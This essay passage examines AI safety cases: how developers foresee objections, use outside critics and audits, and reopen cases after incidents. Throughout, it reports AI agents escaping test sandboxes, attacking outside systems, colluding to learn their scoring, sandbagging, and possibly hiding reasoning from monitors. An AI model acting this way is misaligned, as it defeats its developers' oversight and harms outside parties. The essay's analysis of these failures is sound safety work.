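4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

Each claim has known objections. An agent might avoid trying the strategies that training is supposed to reward, and so never become good at debating honestly (claim 1). A dishonest debater might construct an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it (claim 2). The paper describes these as open research problems and says that the argument could become compelling if researchers solved them.

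Debate is also a response to the regress, because the judge does not have to examine every possible objection. The critic chooses the most damaging one, the defender replies, and the critic attacks the weakest point of the reply. With five objections to every argument and a depth of four, a complete answer requires 780 replies, but the judge in a debate would follow a single line of four replies. This shortcut depends on the critic choosing well, which is why the problem of the very long argument is so serious.

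A research institute risks little by publishing unresolved objections, because it has no product to release. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when it described the gaps in its monitoring. M's developer would be under more pressure than either, since admitting a serious unresolved objection could delay M's release.

### Was O4 foreseeable before July 2026?

After a disaster, people tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with accounts of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than did readers who were not told. The fair way to judge O4 (that the test environment was not isolated) is therefore to consider only what people knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

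The general objection had been in print for almost two years. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had gone outside the intended limits of a cybersecurity exercise. The target was broken, so the model got the answer from a part of the testing system that a configuration mistake had left exposed. The template by Goemans and colleagues came out two months later and omits O4, which shows that people who know the field well can miss an objection that is already on record.

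OpenAI also had private evidence. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had told to post its results only on an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour looking for a way around its sandbox, found one, and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, after the attack, but had restored access several weeks earlier, so it must have known about the escape before the attack.

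Two employees had also warned executives by email months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. The emails are only indirect evidence that anyone foresaw O4, because they were about monitoring, and a company can monitor badly in a well-isolated environment. Nobody has published how many other warnings the executives received, or how many of those were about problems that never occurred.

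Based on the public evidence alone, a developer writing a safety case in June 2026 should have included O4, and OpenAI had a much stronger reason to include it. The details of the attack were harder to foresee. A team could have predicted that an agent might escape without predicting that hundreds would cooperate. METR investigated in August and found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

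It is less clear what a reasonable answer to O4 would have achieved. The earlier escape happened during an internal evaluation, but the safeguards OpenAI described afterwards mainly covered its employees' use of the long-running model. In August, OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and frontier training runs, which it had considered the highest risk. The July attack came from another evaluation. OpenAI had apparently improved its safeguards for internal use without doing the same for all its evaluations.

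Safety engineers can catch this mistake by first drawing a boundary around everything that counts as the system, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. If the boundary is too small, the safety case will omit some of the risks the designer is responsible for. M's argument has this fault because it treats M as the system and the test machines as part of the surroundings, although the developer controls both.

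Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. If four leading developers made similar mistakes, the cause is unlikely to be bad luck at one company.

OpenAI now gives a much fuller answer to O4. In November, it said that it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of its test systems. It also monitors them. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A critic could object that this allows up to an hour before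 a pause, which is how long the earlier model needed to escape the sandbox.

### Giving someone else the job of objecting

Developers have started to assign someone to raise objections instead of relying on the author to think of them. Clymer and colleagues proposed the most thorough version, a risk case written by independent experts. OpenAI's dissent report is similar, but an employee writes it and the training team answers it.

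Employees have advantages as critics because they know the system, can see confidential records and can start well before release. But their careers depend on the company, and someone who remembers executives dismissing two colleagues' emails may write a milder dissent. A developer could reduce this problem by letting dissenters report directly to the board and by judging them on the flaws they find, even when those flaws cause expensive delays.

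Outside reviewers are more independent but often see less, though this may matter little when the task is small. OpenAI accidentally let automated graders score the written reasoning of some recent models during training. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what the grader likes and hide what it is really doing, which would make it harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed the mistake and published its evidence that the training had not caused this problem. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis after discussing it with staff at both organisations. Redwood was reviewing a single claim with a small body of evidence, so it could examine the question in much more depth than a reviewer of a hundred-page risk report could.

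Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to some unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems. They will assess four claims:

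- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims amount to a small safety case that someone else will test. The last claim deserves the most attention because, if models could hide their reasoning, detecting no attempts would be poor evidence that they had made none.

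OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects what they can judge. It can publish information based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm. These rules are sensible because readers will at least know that something is missing, though a determined company could still use them to remove the most persuasive evidence.

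Zvi approves of the four choices, but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also says former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Adler's division of labour works only if critics have the evidence. These evaluators see much more of it than METR did in 2025, but they don't yet see everything they ask for.

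A company can withdraw from all these arrangements, so some lawmakers want audits that it can't refuse. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for statutory audits of AI developers. The usefulness of such an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. Checking that a developer followed its own published procedure is fairly easy, but an auditor could approve M's paperwork without asking whether the proxy tasks resemble real attacks. Judging the argument itself takes rarer skills, and two competent auditors may disagree, as the experts did about AI-generated defeaters.

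Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. If the result is not entirely positive, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify any it rejects. An AI law could similarly require developers to answer objections while leaving them free to disagree.

### Whether safety cases bias their authors

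These critics would be less needed if authors could judge their own arguments fairly. Researchers disagree about whether writing a safety case makes fair judgment easier or harder.

Joshua Clymer expects clearer thinking to be the main benefit of safety cases. Working on them made him notice, for instance, that a problem could be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to be dangerous after release. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times. An author who has to write down why test results apply to real use is likely to notice this problem.

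Ryan Greenblatt expects the opposite effect, because someone writing a safety case has to argue that a model is safe. He also worries about people designing tests for safety cases when nobody would act differently if the tests indicated danger. He would prefer them to collect relevant evidence, since people disagree so much about the risks.

The best-known example of the bias is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British air force reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, soon after the safety case was finished, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found that the writers of the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. They had left about 40 per cent of the listed hazards open and another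 30 per cent unclassified, and their customer signed the work off. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the practice but renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start from the danger.

The Nimrod safety case went badly wrong in the way Greenblatt fears, but writing it may not have caused the bias. The assumption was older than the document, and engineers might have been as complacent without the document. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Researchers could test whether writing a safety case causes bias by asking one group to argue that a system is safe and another to estimate the same system's risk, then comparing the flaws each group finds.

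Clymer and Greenblatt could both be partly right. Making every step explicit probably helps anyone who wants to find the flaws, and being asked to reach a particular conclusion probably makes people less willing to look for them. A risk report keeps the explicit steps without setting the conclusion in advance, and both researchers prefer it for the near future. But calling the document a risk report is a weak remedy. Anthropic presumably still hoped to find that the risk was low, and METR still found an acceleration scenario that Anthropic had missed.

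### When to reopen a closed case

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its chapter on safety, a developer should justify in detail why the risks from a model are acceptable, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a duty to foresee objections, but it concerns ways the justification might fail in the future.

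The developer must then update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. The code's examples include:

- one of the stated conditions has come true;
- the model's abilities have changed, perhaps because of further training or new tools;
- people are using the model in significantly different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
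- new findings have cast doubt on the tests.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reconsider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. A fixed schedule is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. The other triggers are still needed, since O4 became urgent within days in July 2026.

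OpenAI's guidelines for training are stricter on one point. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should activate its plan for pausing all affected training runs without first establishing that the problem is real. This is reasonable during training, when a pause delays the company's work and costs it money but takes nothing away from users. People could abuse this rule if any vague doubt were enough, so the person who reports a problem should have to explain which step of the argument it affects.

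Companies also use capability thresholds as triggers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every policy METR studied in 2024 relied on them. In late 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies should show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss most of O3 (that later tools will raise M's ability), because a new tool can make M more dangerous without changing M.

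M's developer could apply these triggers as follows.

| Event after release | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a tool that lets M work unsupervised for days | O3 | Reopen the case and repeat the tests with the tool |
| Six months pass without any news | O3 | Reopen it, because the developer limited its claim to six months |
| Researchers find a model that taught itself to underperform and resisted fine-tuning | O2 | Reopen it, as the developer promised |
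| Real attackers begin to rely on a skill that no proxy task covers | O1 | Reopen it and add a task |
| Another company's test machines turn out to be online | O4 | Check M's machines, and reopen the case if they have the same fault |
| A critic repeats that M might be sandbagging, without a new reason | O2 | Refer the critic to the existing answer |

The developer also has to decide what to do with M in the meantime. In October 2026, three American government agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should check that monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart the agents, and resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Stopping a released model is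 more disruptive because hospitals or businesses may rely on it. The developer could first withdraw the feature that the new objection concerns, such as M's ability to run programs, and leave the rest available while it investigates.

David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, thinks companies rely far too much on correcting their mistakes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that fixing problems only when they emerge effectively guarantees failures. OpenAI replies, in effect, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to learn from limited, monitored use. OpenAI is right that some objections will emerge only in use, but learning this way is acceptable only if the first failure is small. When the model posted its results on a public website,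 OpenAI could close the post and improve its monitoring. A developer that expects a much worse first failure has to answer the objection before anyone uses the model.
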